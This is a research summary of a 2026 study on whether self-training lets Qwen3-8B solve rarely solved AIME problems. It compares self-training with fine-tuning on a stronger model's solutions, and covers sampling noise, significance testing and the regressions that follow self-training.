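A model can raise its average score by solving familiar problems more reliably. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for progress on hard problems by tracking individual AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions or on those of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The fine-tuning comparisons used about the same problems and number of solutions.

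They first drew 1,408 solutions to each of the 60 AIME problems from the untrained model. It solved 22 of the problems at most five times each, a solve rate below 0.4%. The last column shows how many of these 22 problems the model solved at a statistically significantly higher rate after training. Where a row has three values, they come from separate training runs.

| Solutions from | Training method | Change in AIME accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems that improved |
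|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on majority answers | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on correct answers | +1.8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fine-tuning on correct answers | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The second and fourth rows used the same answer check, so verifier errors don't explain the difference between them. At a solve rate of 0.4%, eight attempts have about a 3% chance of including a correct solution, so self-training rarely produces a correct example for such a problem. The stronger model supplied solutions that Qwen would rarely have written.

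The advantage of training on the stronger model's solutions is less certain on the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Across three runs, it improved performance on five of them, while all the self-training runs together improved performance on two. This difference could be due to chance. The reinforcement-learning result may also be too low, because that model had begun repeating itself endlessly.

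Earlier reports of newly solved problems may partly reflect luck in sampling. Xu and colleagues tested the same untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second test, it solved seven of 25 problems that it had never solved in the first. Their significance test, which compares each result with the larger pool of 1,408 solutions, found no improvements when they applied it to the untrained model.

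Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, mostly of medium difficulty, fine-tuning on its own correct answers raised its average accuracy by 5.6 points, but it then usually failed 106 problems it had usually solved before. After fine-tuning on majority answers, it usually failed 88 such problems. Repeated tests of the model without fine-tuning typically showed about eight problems changing from usually solved to usually failed.

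The study covers one model and only about 270 training steps, so longer self-training might achieve more. It also didn't include a run trained on unfiltered solutions, so its results can't show whether the filter helped or hurt on the hardest problems.
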